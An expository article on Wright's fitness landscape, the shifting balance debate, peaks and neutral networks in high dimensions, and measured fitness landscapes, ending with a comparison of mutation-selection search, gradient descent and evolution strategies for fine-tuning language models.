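# Wright's fitness landscape as a model of optimization in evolution and AI

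## What did Wright's landscape show, and what was it for?

A fitness landscape is a model in evolutionary biology that assigns a fitness to every possible genotype and represents it as height on a map. The American geneticist Sewall Wright (1889–1988) introduced it in 1932 to explain how mutation, selection and chance together change a species. Natural selection moves a population uphill. Wright wanted to know how a population at the top of a low hill could reach a higher one across a valley. Biologists have argued over his answer, the shifting balance theory, ever since.

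Researchers in artificial intelligence use a similar picture to describe neural network training. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output for any input. Its loss measures its error on the training data, so every setting of the parameters has a loss, much as every genotype has a fitness. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Although training lowers loss while selection raises fitness, either process may stop at a poor place if it only ever takes the next improving step.

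Most genes exist in several variants, or alleles, and an organism's combination of variants is its genotype. A genotype's fitness is its expected reproductive success, and a population's fitness is the average across its members. Only ratios matter, so a genotype with fitness 0.95 leaves on average 95 offspring for every 100 left by a genotype with fitness 1. Epistasis means that a variant's effect depends on which other variants are present. Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of variants, which occurs because each generation inherits a finite sample of its parents' genes. A formula in Wright's *Statistical Genetics and Evolution* (1942) implies that a variant at 50% frequency typically shifts by about 11 percentage points in one generation in a population of 10, and by about 1 point in a population of 1,000.

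### The paper of 1932

Wright published the theory in mathematical form in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931). According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, Wright's mentor, the geneticist Edward East, was organizing an international congress for 1932 and feared that biologists would not understand the theory without pictures. The short paper Wright read at the congress, *The Roles of Mutation, Inbreeding, Crossbreeding and Selection in Evolution*, contains the first drawing of the landscape.

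Wright's landscape starts from the number of possible gene combinations. He supposed that a species has about 1,000 genes with ten variants each. That gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far more than the number of particles in the universe, so any living population contains only a tiny fraction of them.

Wright could draw small cases exactly. Five genes with two variants each give 32 combinations, which form the corners of a five-dimensional cube. Each corner is one gene replacement away from five others and two replacements away from ten. Showing fitness as well requires a sixth dimension. For the full 1,000 genes, with ten variants each, the map would need about 9,000 dimensions. Each gene adds nine because the frequency of its tenth variant follows from the other nine. After noting this, Wright drew a flat contour map with unlabelled axes, marking peaks with plus signs and valleys with minus signs.

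The landscape has many peaks because of epistasis, meaning that a gene variant's effect depends on the other variants present. If each variant had the same effect regardless of the others, a population could improve one gene at a time until it reached the single best genotype. Wright expected variants that work well in one combination to work badly in others, and Skipper and Dietrich (2012) report in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape* that he estimated there were 10⁸⁰⁰ peaks. He calculated this number from assumptions, without measuring fitness. He supposed that only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations might be as good as those a species already has, which leaves 10⁹⁰⁰, and then grouped these into clusters of 10¹⁰⁰ similar combinations.

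Selection brings a species to the nearest peak on such a surface and holds it there. Wright wrote that "the problem of evolution" was to find a mechanism by which a species "may continually find its way from lower to higher peaks". Pigliucci doubts that this is a problem. Selection may do little more than remove organisms that are not good enough, and a species whose environment keeps changing may struggle just to hold its present position. Wright's problem is pressing only if species do keep reaching higher peaks, which he largely assumed in his 1932 paper.

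### A valley between two genes

Two genes are enough to show the difficulty. Take a haploid organism, one that carries a single copy of each gene, and give its four genotypes these fitnesses:

| Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 |
| Ab | 0.95 |
| aB | 0.95 |
| AB | 1.10 |

Variants A and B each lower fitness alone but raise it together. The genotype with neither variant (ab) is a peak, and so is the genotype with both (AB), because any single mutation from either one lowers fitness.

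Suppose that every member of a large population is ab. An Ab mutant leaves 5% fewer offspring than an ab individual, and its line soon dies out. An AB individual would leave 10% more, but it needs two rare mutations in the same line of descent, and in a sexual species mating then separates them. A rare AB individual nearly always mates with an ab. If the two genes lie on different chromosomes, the AB combination survives only half the time, so the number of AB individuals falls to 1.10 × 0.5 = 0.55 of its previous value each generation, and the population stays at ab.

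Drift offers a way across. The geneticist Motoo Kimura published a general formula in 1962 for the chance that one mutant's descendants eventually take over a population. For N haploid individuals and a mutant with fitness 1 + s, where everyone else has fitness 1, the chance is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For Ab, s is −0.05, so the formula gives it about a 6% chance of taking over a population of 10 and about a 4 in 10⁴⁵ chance in a population of 1,000. A mutation with no effect on fitness would have a 10% chance in the population of 10, so selection only mildly reduces Ab's chance at that size. Once Ab has taken over, AB is about 16% fitter than the rest of the population, and each new AB mutant in the small population has about a 28% chance of taking over. Wright gave a corresponding result for organisms with two copies of each gene, in which a harmful mutation of strength s takes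 over with probability 2s/(e^(4Ns) − 1).

By the same arithmetic, a tiny population also accumulates harmful mutations that don't lead to anything fitter, and most mutations are of this kind. So Wright expected a species that stayed very small for long to die out.

### Shifting balance

Wright's 1932 paper compares what happens to a population on a peak under several conditions. More mutation or weaker selection spreads it down the slopes, while less mutation or stronger selection gathers it near the summit. If the environment changes, the peaks move and a large population follows slowly. A very small population wanders off its peak towards extinction. A medium-sized population also wanders, with little chance of finding a better peak. Wright preferred a large species made up of many small local groups that exchange a few migrants. Evolution in such a species goes through three phases.

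In phase I, drift changes the frequencies of variants in each group at random. Most groups stay near the old peak, but a few lose fitness and stray into a valley, as when Ab takes over a group of ten. Phase II begins when one of these groups reaches the lower slope of a higher peak. Selection within the group now favours AB, which replaces Ab and brings the group to the top. In phase III, the fitter group grows and sends out more migrants than its neighbours. The migrants bring enough copies of A and B to move the neighbouring groups to the new peak, and the process repeats until the whole species has moved.

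This requires an intermediate rate of migration. Wright worked through a case with groups of 1,000 in which each of two recessive variants carries a disadvantage of 0.001 and the double recessive has an advantage of 0.01. If groups take 1% of their members from the wider species each generation, their variant frequencies stay close to those of the species. At 0.1%, most groups keep the old type and a few come close to the better one. At 0.01%, most groups end up at the better peak, but groups that isolated also send out few migrants to spread the better type to others.

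In Wright's theory, drift therefore supplied differences between groups for selection to act on, as mutation supplies differences between individuals. Several contemporaries, including Julian Huxley and R. A. Fisher, thought Wright was claiming that much of the difference between species serves no purpose. In *Surfaces of Selective Value Revisited* (1988), Wright replied that his main interest had always been adaptive evolution.

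Computer scientists later developed a comparable search method, simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a trial solution. *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* (Coyne, Barton and Turelli, 1997) draws the comparison. The program keeps every improvement and accepts a change for the worse, from fitness w to w*, with probability (w*/w)^(2N), where N corresponds to population size. The search moves almost freely when N is small but gets stuck at the nearest peak when N is large. If N starts small and rises slowly enough, the search is certain to reach the highest peak. The comparison supports Wright's idea as a method of optimization, but Coyne and colleagues see no reason to think that natural populations follow such a schedule, crashing and slowly regrowing for each new adaptation.

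### Two readings of the map

So far each point on the map has been a genotype, but Wright also used points to represent whole populations. The axes are then the frequencies of gene variants, from 0 to 1, and the height is the population's mean fitness. Skipper and Dietrich call these the genotype and population interpretations.

The two-gene example shows how much they can differ. Let p be the frequency of A and q the frequency of B, and let the genes combine at random. Mean fitness is then

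w = 1 − 0.05p − 0.05q + 0.20pq.

The heights at the four corners of this surface, where p and q are each 0 or 1, are the fitnesses of the four genotypes, and the surface is smooth between them. The route from ab to AB that dips least has its lowest point at p = q = 1/4, where w is 0.9875. The drop is only 1.25% on the population reading, compared with 5% on the genotype reading, because a population at that point is a mixture in which most members are still ab and a few are already AB. Past that point, selection alone carries the population to AB.

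For the population reading Wright had a rule of motion. In an organism with two copies of each gene, selection changes the frequency p of a variant in one generation by

change in p = [p(1 − p) / 2w] × dw/dp.

The last term is the slope of the surface. If a higher frequency of the variant would raise mean fitness, the variant spreads. The factor p(1 − p) measures how much variation is available. It is greatest when the two variants are equally common and zero when only one is left, so selection cannot move a population along an axis on which everyone is alike. For haploids, the equation omits the 2.

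The rule holds only if each genotype's fitness stays constant whatever the rest of the population is like. Mating must also be random, and variants of different genes must occur together no more often than they would by chance, which requires selection to be weak compared with recombination, the reshuffling of genes. Mutation, migration and drift also move the population. In 1942 Wright complained that readers had misunderstood how he used the rule, and he stressed that it applies only under the assumptions used to derive it.

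If fitness depends on who else is present, selection can lead a population downhill, to lower mean fitness. For example, some microbes in a dish might secrete a digestive enzyme that benefits them all. If secreting lowers a microbe's own fitness by 0.1 and every microbe gains 0.3x, where x is the share of secretors, then a secretor has fitness 0.9 + 0.3x and a non-secretor has 1 + 0.3x. Non-secretors are always ahead by 0.1, so they spread until no secretors remain. Mean fitness is 1 + 0.2x, so it falls from about 1.2, when nearly all the microbes secrete, to 1.0.

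Mean fitness can also fall when fitnesses are constant, if several genes recombine, as the statistician P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964. A population with equal numbers of ab and AB from the example above has a mean fitness of 1.05. After one round of selection and random mating, with the genes on different chromosomes, about a quarter of its members are Ab or aB and the mean is about 1.03. Coyne and colleagues note that for most kinds of selection on many genes, no quantity is certain to rise in every generation. This is a reason not to treat evolution as a process that maximizes mean fitness, but Coyne and colleagues do not count it against shifting balance, since populations can still settle into alternative stable states and drift can still move them from one to another.

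The historian William Provine made the double reading notorious in his 1986 biography of Wright. He objected that the axes have no units or gradations on the genotype reading, so nothing could produce the smooth surface Wright drew. He also called the two versions "mathematically wholly incompatible and incommensurable", in a passage that Khan quotes in *Notes on Sewall Wright*. Wright replied in 1988 that Provine had mistaken a metaphor for a mathematical model. He explained that the 1932 map showed genotypes packed side by side, each among neighbours that differ from it by one gene replacement. Pigliucci objects that no measure of distance allows genotypes to be packed that way on a flat page.

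Provine was right about the drawing, but his charge goes too far as a claim about the mathematics. If genes combine at random, one can calculate the population surface from the genotype fitnesses, as in the two-gene case. But one cannot assume that a valley on one surface has the same depth on the other. Coyne and colleagues give a natural example, bill size in birds. Where seeds are either small or large, a bird with a medium-sized bill may feed badly, yet a population with a medium average bill size can do well if it contains both small-billed and large-billed birds.

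### The dispute over shifting balance

Fisher, another leading mathematical geneticist of the time, thought the three phases unnecessary because ordinary selection among individuals in a large population was enough, helped by new mutations and a changing environment. The disagreement lasted until Fisher's death and divided the field into camps. Crow (1994), in *Sewall Wright*, traces it to their views of gene interactions and random fluctuation, which Fisher regarded as noise that impedes selection and Wright regarded as an opportunity.

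Wright never mathematically analyzed more than one phase at a time. Coyne and colleagues examined the whole theory in 1997 and granted that phases I and II can happen under some conditions, but those conditions are narrow. In the simplest model, where individuals with two different copies of a gene have fitness reduced by s, the rate of valley crossing falls exponentially with N × s and is usually tiny once that product exceeds 10. Drift may also be unnecessary, because a change in the environment can temporarily remove a valley, and a ridge can connect two peaks with no loss of fitness.

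They judged Phase III weaker still. A few carriers can be enough to spread a clearly useful mutation across a thinly populated area, but not a new peak, because its variants are harmful while rare. The boundary between old and new types tends to stall in such areas. A fitter group also doesn't necessarily send out more migrants, since in many models of population growth higher fitness leaves population size unchanged or even lowers it. If different groups evolve different parts of a complex adaptation, interbreeding breaks the parts up before they can come together.

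Defenders of Wright's shifting balance process replied in 1998. Steven Peck, Stephen Ellner and Fred Gould built a spatial simulation in which the process worked. Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight collected experiments on selection among groups, along with evidence that epistasis is real and that most species consist of partly separate populations. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (2000), in *Is Wright's Shifting Balance Process Important in Evolution?*, answered that evidence for each component is not evidence for the particular sequence Wright proposed.

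In one of the disputed experiments, William Muir bred hens from the most productive cages, each holding nine full sisters. After six generations, egg-laying had risen almost to the level of an unselected control line. Wade and Goodnight cited this as a success for group selection where selection of individuals had failed. But the experiment included no selection of individuals, as Coyne and colleagues pointed out, and the control hens lived in single cages, where they could not peck one another. Breeding from whole cages had produced gentler hens, a change that did not require crossing a valley in the fitness landscape.

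The best-known case from nature is *Linanthus parryae*, a small annual of the Mojave Desert with blue flowers in some patches and white in others. In 1943 Wright analysed the pattern and attributed it to drift among local groups. In 2007 Douglas Schemske and Paulette Bierzychudek reported evidence that selection maintains the difference, which to Pigliucci seems to undermine the example. Even on Wright's interpretation, the flower was relevant only to phase I, since nobody had seen a fitter colour spread from one group through the species.

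Shifting balance may still happen. Coyne and colleagues say the theory is too complicated for anyone to test whether adaptations commonly arise by it, and they reject it chiefly because simpler selection explains nearly all the observations at least as well. Crow thought it possible that evolution usually works as Fisher described and that some innovations arise as Wright described. In 1988, Wright wrote of his own theory and those of Fisher, Haldane and Kimura that "all four are valid". Fisher had raised a more basic objection in letters to Wright before the 1932 congress. He argued that with thousands of dimensions to move in, a population might hardly ever be on a true peak.

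## Do separate peaks survive in thousands of dimensions?

In May 1931 Fisher wrote to Wright that stable peaks become scarcer as the number of dimensions grows. According to Skipper and Dietrich, Fisher expected a single peak with ridges, whereas Wright saw a range of hills.

Fisher's argument depends on the number of directions in which a population can move. A flat point on a curve is a peak if the curve bends down there. With n directions, the surface must bend down along every one of them. If each direction is equally likely to bend up or down, independently of the others, a flat point is a peak with probability 1/2ⁿ. That is 1 in 4 for two directions, about 1 in 1,000 for ten, and about 1 in 10³⁰¹ for a thousand. Nearly all flat points in a thousand dimensions are therefore saddle points, where some directions lead up and others down, so a population there can keep climbing.

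This assumes that the coin tosses are independent, which is doubtful for genotypes. With n genes of two variants each, a genotype has n neighbours one mutation away and is a peak if it is fitter than all of them. If the tosses were independent, each of the 2ⁿ genotypes would be a peak with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the landscape would have one peak on average, however many genes it had. But all n comparisons involve the same genotype, and if its fitness is very high, it will probably be fitter than every neighbour.

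Suppose instead that every genotype has a random fitness unrelated to that of its neighbours. Among a genotype and its n neighbours, each is equally likely to be the fittest, so the genotype is a peak with probability 1/(n + 1). The expected number of peaks is 2ⁿ/(n + 1), or about 93 for 10 genes and about 50,000 for 20. Pahujani and Krug (2025) point out in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* that this supports both Fisher and Wright, because as genes are added, peaks become a smaller share of all genotypes but their number grows. For Wright's case of 1,000 genes with ten variants each, the corresponding formula gives about 10⁹⁹⁶ peaks, more than his estimate of 10⁸⁰⁰.

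Most organisms function much like their one-mutation neighbours, so real fitnesses are less random than this. In 1987 Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin described the NK model, whose landscapes range from smooth to random. Fitness in the model is the average of contributions from N genes, and each gene's contribution depends on its own variant and those of K other genes. If K is 2 and each gene has two variants, a gene and its two partners have eight possible combinations, and the model draws a random contribution for each. If K is 0, there is no epistasis and only one peak. If K is N − 1, a single mutation redraws every contribution, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitnesses.

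*Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (Østman and Adami, 2013) reports that landscapes of 20 genes had 98 peaks on average when each gene interacted with two others (K = 2) and 720 when each interacted with four (K = 4), compared with about 50,000 for random fitnesses. With K held at 8, the number of peaks grew exponentially as the number of genes, N, rose from 21 to 30. In this model, extra dimensions do not remove peaks, and Fisher's single peak requires genes that hardly interact.

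### Networks of viable genotypes

We cannot infer from the number of peaks how deep the valleys between them are. In 1997 the theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets and the mathematician Janko Gravner studied whether a species could avoid valleys entirely. In their model each genotype is independently viable with probability p, and all viable genotypes are equally fit. Once p exceeds about 1/n, many of the viable genotypes belong to one giant network, in which a series of single mutations can lead from any member to any other through viable genotypes alone. Mathematicians call the appearance of such a network percolation.

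Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets, in *Percolation on fitness landscapes*, explain the threshold with a branching argument. A viable genotype has n neighbours, and on average np of them are viable. Each of these leads to about np further viable genotypes, because paths in so many dimensions rarely meet again soon. The chains of viable genotypes die out and leave only small clusters if np is below 1, but some keep growing until they merge if np is above 1.

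With n = 1,000 and p = 0.002, a viable genotype has two viable neighbours on average. Let q be the chance that the chains starting from a genotype die out. This happens only if the chains through each of its viable neighbours die out too, which gives

q = e^(2(q − 1)).

The solution is q ≈ 0.20, so about 80% of viable genotypes belong to the giant network, even though 99.8% of all genotypes are inviable. About 14% of viable genotypes have no viable neighbour. On a flat square grid, where each square has only four neighbours, a giant network would appear only once about 59% of the squares were viable.

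Gavrilets called this a holey landscape, a nearly flat surface with holes where genotypes are inviable. A population spreads along the network by mutation and drift. Selection removes the mutants that fall into holes but does not favor any of the rest.

Two populations can become separate species in this way. Suppose two haploid populations both start as ab, with the two genes on different chromosomes. AB is inviable, while ab, Ab and aB are equally fit. Variant A takes over one population by drift, and variant B takes over the other. The populations are now on opposite sides of the hole at AB, and neither has crossed it or lost any fitness. But if they meet and mate, a quarter of their offspring are AB and die. After ten such pairs of changes, only about 6% of the hybrids survive.

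A landscape can have both a giant network and a huge number of peaks. Suppose again that there are 1,000 genes, and that each genotype's fitness is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. By the calculation above, the fittest 0.2% of genotypes form a giant network, and a similar calculation puts about half of all peaks on it. A population could travel between any two of these peaks without its fitness falling below 0.998. But only a small population could drift across the shallow dips along the way, which act as valleys for a large one. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.2% takes over a population of 100 about 80% as often as a neutral one, but it practically never takes over a population of 10,000.

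### Do the assumptions matter?

The 1997 model assumes that fitnesses are random, independent and all-or-nothing. Gravner, Gavrilets and Damien Pitman later relaxed the assumption of independence. In one of their models, an organism has n continuous traits, such as size and weight, and viable combinations occur in clumps. The fraction of combinations that must be viable for a giant cluster to form falls to about 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a million with 20 traits. In another model, neighbouring genotypes often share the same traits and therefore the same fitness. The chance of a giant cluster doesn't steadily rise or fall as correlation increases.

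The results are less favourable to percolation when particular pairs of gene variants are incompatible. The average number of viable genotypes per random landscape can then be enormous even though most landscapes have none, because a few landscapes with very many raise the average. Gravner and colleagues found that viable genotypes in this model form large blocks, but these may not all belong to one network. Percolation can therefore occur without independent fitnesses, but thousands of dimensions do not guarantee it.

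Østman and Adami doubt that evolving populations would use the ridges even where they exist. In their NK landscapes with 20 genes, the highest peaks are closer together than expected by chance, and the valleys between them are narrow and shallow. They also simulated populations of 100 that could reach a target either by two mutations, through an intermediate with fitness 0.7, or along a longer ridge with no loss of fitness. Unless mutations were very rare, the populations crossed the valley. In *Holey Fitness Landscapes*, a post from the BEACON Center, an American research centre for evolution, simulated populations also crossed quite deep valleys, but holes with zero fitness slowed them greatly.

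These simulations show that all-or-nothing fitness exaggerates how much a valley obstructs a population, but they are weaker evidence against ridges. Østman and Adami concede that 20 genes are too few to meet Gavrilets's criterion for high dimension. Their populations also had only one ridge available, whereas a landscape with thousands of dimensions could have many. They take the growing number of peaks in the NK model as evidence that neutral ridges do not appear. But the model calculates fitness by averaging random decimal numbers, so two neighbouring genotypes almost never have exactly equal fitness, and exactly neutral ridges could not appear however many genes it had.

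### Networks in RNA and metabolism

RNA gave biologists their first detailed look at such networks, because a computer can use a short RNA molecule's sequence to predict how it folds. Folding depends on pairs of letters that bind each other, and several different pairs can bind. A G–C pair can change to G–U and then to A–U, one mutation at a time, and the two letters still bind at each step. In the 1990s Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana and their colleagues found that chains of such changes can lead to sequences that have almost nothing in common but still fold into the same shape. These chains form neutral networks, which are sets of genotypes with equal or nearly equal fitness, connected by single mutations.

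Wagner's *High-Dimensional Adaptive Landscapes Facilitate Evolutionary Innovation* describes similar networks in metabolism. Wagner's group listed about 5,000 known chemical reactions and defined a metabolism by which of them an organism can carry out, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. For each metabolism, they calculated which foods, such as glucose or ethanol, could supply all its carbon. They then added or removed one reaction at a time, keeping only changes that left this list of foods the same. Two metabolisms in the same network could share fewer than 25% of their reactions. The new abilities one step away also differed across a network, so a population drifting through it would come within a step of many innovations.

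Sam Greenbury, Ard Louis and Sebastian Ahnert tested in 2022 whether neutral networks help a population find higher fitness. They used computer models of RNA folding, protein folding and the assembly of protein complexes, and gave each shape a random fitness. Even with random fitness values, a population could reach the fittest shape from almost any other without a downhill step, because it could drift along a neutral network until it came to an uphill mutation. This is the strongest support for Fisher's side of the dispute, but it depends on all sequences with the same shape being equally fit, which is unlikely to hold exactly in living cells.

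### Measured landscapes

Laboratory measurements avoid that assumption but cover far fewer dimensions. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial gene for an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Together they raise resistance to the drug cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. The mutations can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, but resistance increases at every step in only 18 of them.

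A purely random landscape gives a baseline for this number. Suppose the start is the least fit genotype and the end is the fittest. An order is passable if each of its four intermediates is fitter than the last, which has a 1 in 24 chance, so about 5 of the 120 orders should be passable. On a smooth landscape, all 120 would be. The enzyme lies between the two, nearer the random landscape. But Weinreich's count leaves out detours through a sixth mutation, which are the routes that extra dimensions would supply.

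Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured a much larger landscape. They edited nine DNA letters in the *Escherichia coli* gene for DHFR, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks, and made nearly all of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible versions. They grew the bacteria together in a low dose of the drug, sequenced them before and after, and calculated each version's fitness from its change in frequency. About 93% of the versions did not work. The team kept the working versions and the non-working ones a single mutation away from a working version, which left a connected landscape of 135,178 genotypes.

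The landscape had 514 peaks. Most (408) were less fit than the ordinary gene, while 74 were high peaks with at least 100 times its resistance. In simulations of a million populations that started from random genotypes and took only uphill steps, 76.5% reached a high peak. A typical high peak was accessible from about 69% of all genotypes, and a typical low peak from only 28 genotypes. High peaks were easy to reach mainly because either of two similar amino acids at one position in the enzyme gives a large advantage. Most simulated populations first acquired one of these amino acids and then climbed to one of many high peaks nearby.

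This result counts against Wright's fear that species usually get stuck on low peaks, but it does not support the other pictures very well either. The high peaks of DHFR were roughly as far apart as randomly chosen genotypes, unlike those in Østman and Adami's model. Detours around valleys did little to make them accessible, so extra dimensions do not explain the result. The success rate also depends partly on where the simulations began. Most starting genotypes had a broken enzyme, and bacteria that depended on the enzyme could hardly have survived with one of those genotypes.

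Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, checked whether DHFR is typical. They reproduced the DHFR result and ran the same simulation on five other measured landscapes, counting the top 14% of peaks as high to match the share in DHFR. Across the six landscapes, 32% to 97% of populations reached a high peak. The lowest figure, for a sea anemone's fluorescent protein, is not far above the roughly 25% they found in completely random landscapes.

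Li and Zhang also corrected Papkou and colleagues' claim that the DHFR landscape has about as many peaks as a maximally rugged landscape of its size. When they shuffled the fitnesses of all its genotypes at random, the number of peaks rose from 514 to about 5,900, so the real landscape is fairly smooth. Populations on it did no better than those on artificial landscapes of similar ruggedness. Across the whole set of landscapes, ruggedness was the main influence on success. Wright's concern is therefore reasonable for only some genes.

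The choice of what to measure can also create an apparent valley. Pahujani and Krug describe a study of 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original SARS-CoV-2 virus from that of the Omicron variant. None of the roughly 1.3 trillion orders in which the mutations could occur strengthened the protein's binding to human cells at every step, yet the virus did evolve. The researchers argued that Omicron spread by evading immunity, so binding strength was the wrong measure of fitness.

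Missing data can also make peaks look separate when a ridge connects them. *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution* reports a deep valley, with no visible ridge, between two improved versions of an artificial enzyme that are 29 mutations apart. That landscape is based on 208 measured sequences, but the 29 mutations alone allow more than 500 million combinations, so a ridge could easily go unnoticed.

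Even the complete landscapes are tiny compared with a whole genome's. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) collected 155 of them, with about 2.2 million sequences in total, which is fewer than the 4.2 million possible versions of a stretch of DNA 11 letters long. Li and Zhang accept that their findings may not carry over to real genomes, since peaks that are inaccessible in a few dimensions often become accessible in very many. Experiments have found separate peaks when only a few sites can change, but none has yet shown whether those peaks stay separate when the rest of the genome can change too.

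### Should biologists drop the metaphor?

Some philosophers concluded that the picture does more harm than good. Kaplan (2008), in *The end of the adaptive landscape metaphor?*, argued for abandoning it. According to Skipper and Dietrich, Kaplan complained that the picture is imprecise, matches no particular mathematical model and has caused more confusion than insight. Biologists may once have needed a simplified drawing, but they now have enough computing power to study the models directly.

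Skipper and Dietrich reply that Kaplan, much like Provine before him, judges a metaphor by the standards of a mathematical model. They think the picture's purpose is to compare what different models imply, and that it has been fruitful even for Wright's critics. Gavrilets, for example, rejected Wright's hills but drew his own landscape to show how species could form without crossing valleys. Skipper and Dietrich also doubt that computers can handle a realistic model of a population's genetics, so they expect biologists to keep simplifying. *Assessing the fitness landscape revolution* (2008) adds that many uses of fitness landscapes have little to do with moving between peaks, so they don't depend on whether Wright's valleys are real.

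Kaplan is right that a drawing of hills is a poor guide to how genotypes connect, since a flat map cannot show detours through higher dimensions. But we can keep the landscape model without the drawing. Papkou and colleagues used a computer to find peaks and uphill paths in a network of genotypes that nobody could draw as hills, and they were testing a concern Wright raised in 1932.

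## How closely does training a neural network resemble climbing a fitness landscape?

One very simple form of mutation and selection follows the same average path as gradient descent. Whitelam (2026) derived this in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* for an algorithm with a single parent, which is one setting of a network's parameters. In each generation, the parent produces M offspring, each a copy of the parent with a small random number added to every parameter. These numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The offspring with the lowest loss replaces the parent, unless the parent's loss is lower.

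Whitelam splits each mutation into a part along the gradient, the direction in which loss rises fastest, and a sideways part at right angles to it. If the mutation is small enough, only the part along the gradient changes the loss, so the winning offspring is simply the one that moved furthest downhill. The sideways parts don't affect which offspring wins, and over many runs they average out to zero. Writing ∇U for the gradient of the loss and |∇U| for its steepness, the average change in the parameters per generation is

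−c × σ × ∇U / |∇U|.

This is normalized gradient descent, in which every step has the same length however steep the slope. The number c depends only on M, the number of offspring. It is about 0.4 for one offspring and 2.5 for 100, so 100 offspring make the descent about six times faster per generation but require 100 times as many evaluations of the loss.

Any single run also wanders sideways at random. Whitelam trained a 241-parameter network to reproduce a sine curve, and the average loss over 480 runs closely matched that of normalized gradient descent, except where the surface became too flat for the size of the mutations. An earlier paper, *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020), had derived the result for one offspring. It also covered a rule that sometimes accepts a worse offspring, as simulated annealing does. Under that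 rule, the average path is ordinary gradient descent, which takes longer steps on steeper slopes.

A sexual population follows a related rule. The Lande equation, which the geneticist Russell Lande developed in the 1970s, predicts how selection changes a population's average traits. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, interprets it as a kind of gradient ascent:

change in average traits = C × gradient of log fitness.

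The matrix C describes how much each trait varies in the population and how the traits vary together. Like the factor p(1 − p) in Wright's rule, it limits selection to the variation available. It can also turn a population away from the steepest route. Suppose leg length and arm length each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. Suppose also that log fitness rises by 0.1 per unit of leg length and falls by 0.05 per unit of arm length. Legs then lengthen by 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. Arms change by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.03, so they lengthen too, although selection favours shorter ones. Plain gradient descent has no such matrix, but popular variants such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter.

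### The cost of blind mutation

Sideways wandering slows the descent because it raises the loss wherever the surface curves upwards. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the curvatures of the surface along its N main directions. With one offspring per generation, the loss falls on average by about

σ|∇U| / √(2π) − σ²(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N) / 4.

The first term is the progress downhill and the second is the cost of wandering. Larger mutations increase both. Whitelam finds the best mutation size and compares the result with a step of gradient descent, whose size depends only on the largest curvature. Gradient descent is faster by a factor of

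2π × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N) / λ_max.

If a network has a million parameters and all the curvatures are equal, mutation is about 6 million times slower. But in trained networks a few directions curve steeply and most are nearly flat, so moving in most directions barely changes the loss. If the k-th largest curvature is proportional to k^(−1.3), mutation is only about 24 times slower, and the factor would stay below 25 however many parameters the network had. Measured exponents range from about 0.8 to 1.3, and at 0.8 mutation is about 470 times slower for a million parameters.

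These factors are more approximate than the result about the average path, which requires only a smooth surface and small mutations. The slowdown formula also assumes the curvature is fixed and positive in every direction, which is often false for real networks. Whitelam calls the formula a plausible scaling argument. When the curvatures are equal, the exact slowdown is known to be closer to 5 million than 6 million.

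### Evolution strategies for language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used mutation to fine-tune language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training a model that already works further on a particular task. The paper's evolution strategy differs a little from Whitelam's algorithm. In each round it makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy and scores the copies on the task. It then shifts the model by a weighted average of the 30 sets of noise, with positive weights for copies that scored above the mean and negative weights for the others. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 copies or more for models with only a few million parameters.

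The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with GRPO, a standard fine-tuning method that generates several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. The evolution strategy did better on all seven models they tested. It raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 31% to 67%, while GRPO raised it to 54%.

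Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. Both studies tested the same two models on Countdown:

| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
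| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the second. Qiu and colleagues had probably compared their method with a poorly performing version of GRPO.

Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged other abilities. As they trained the Qwen model on Countdown, its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for sentences fell by about 10%, and kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped. GRPO caused no such decline. The evolution strategy moved the parameters about 1,000 times further than GRPO did.

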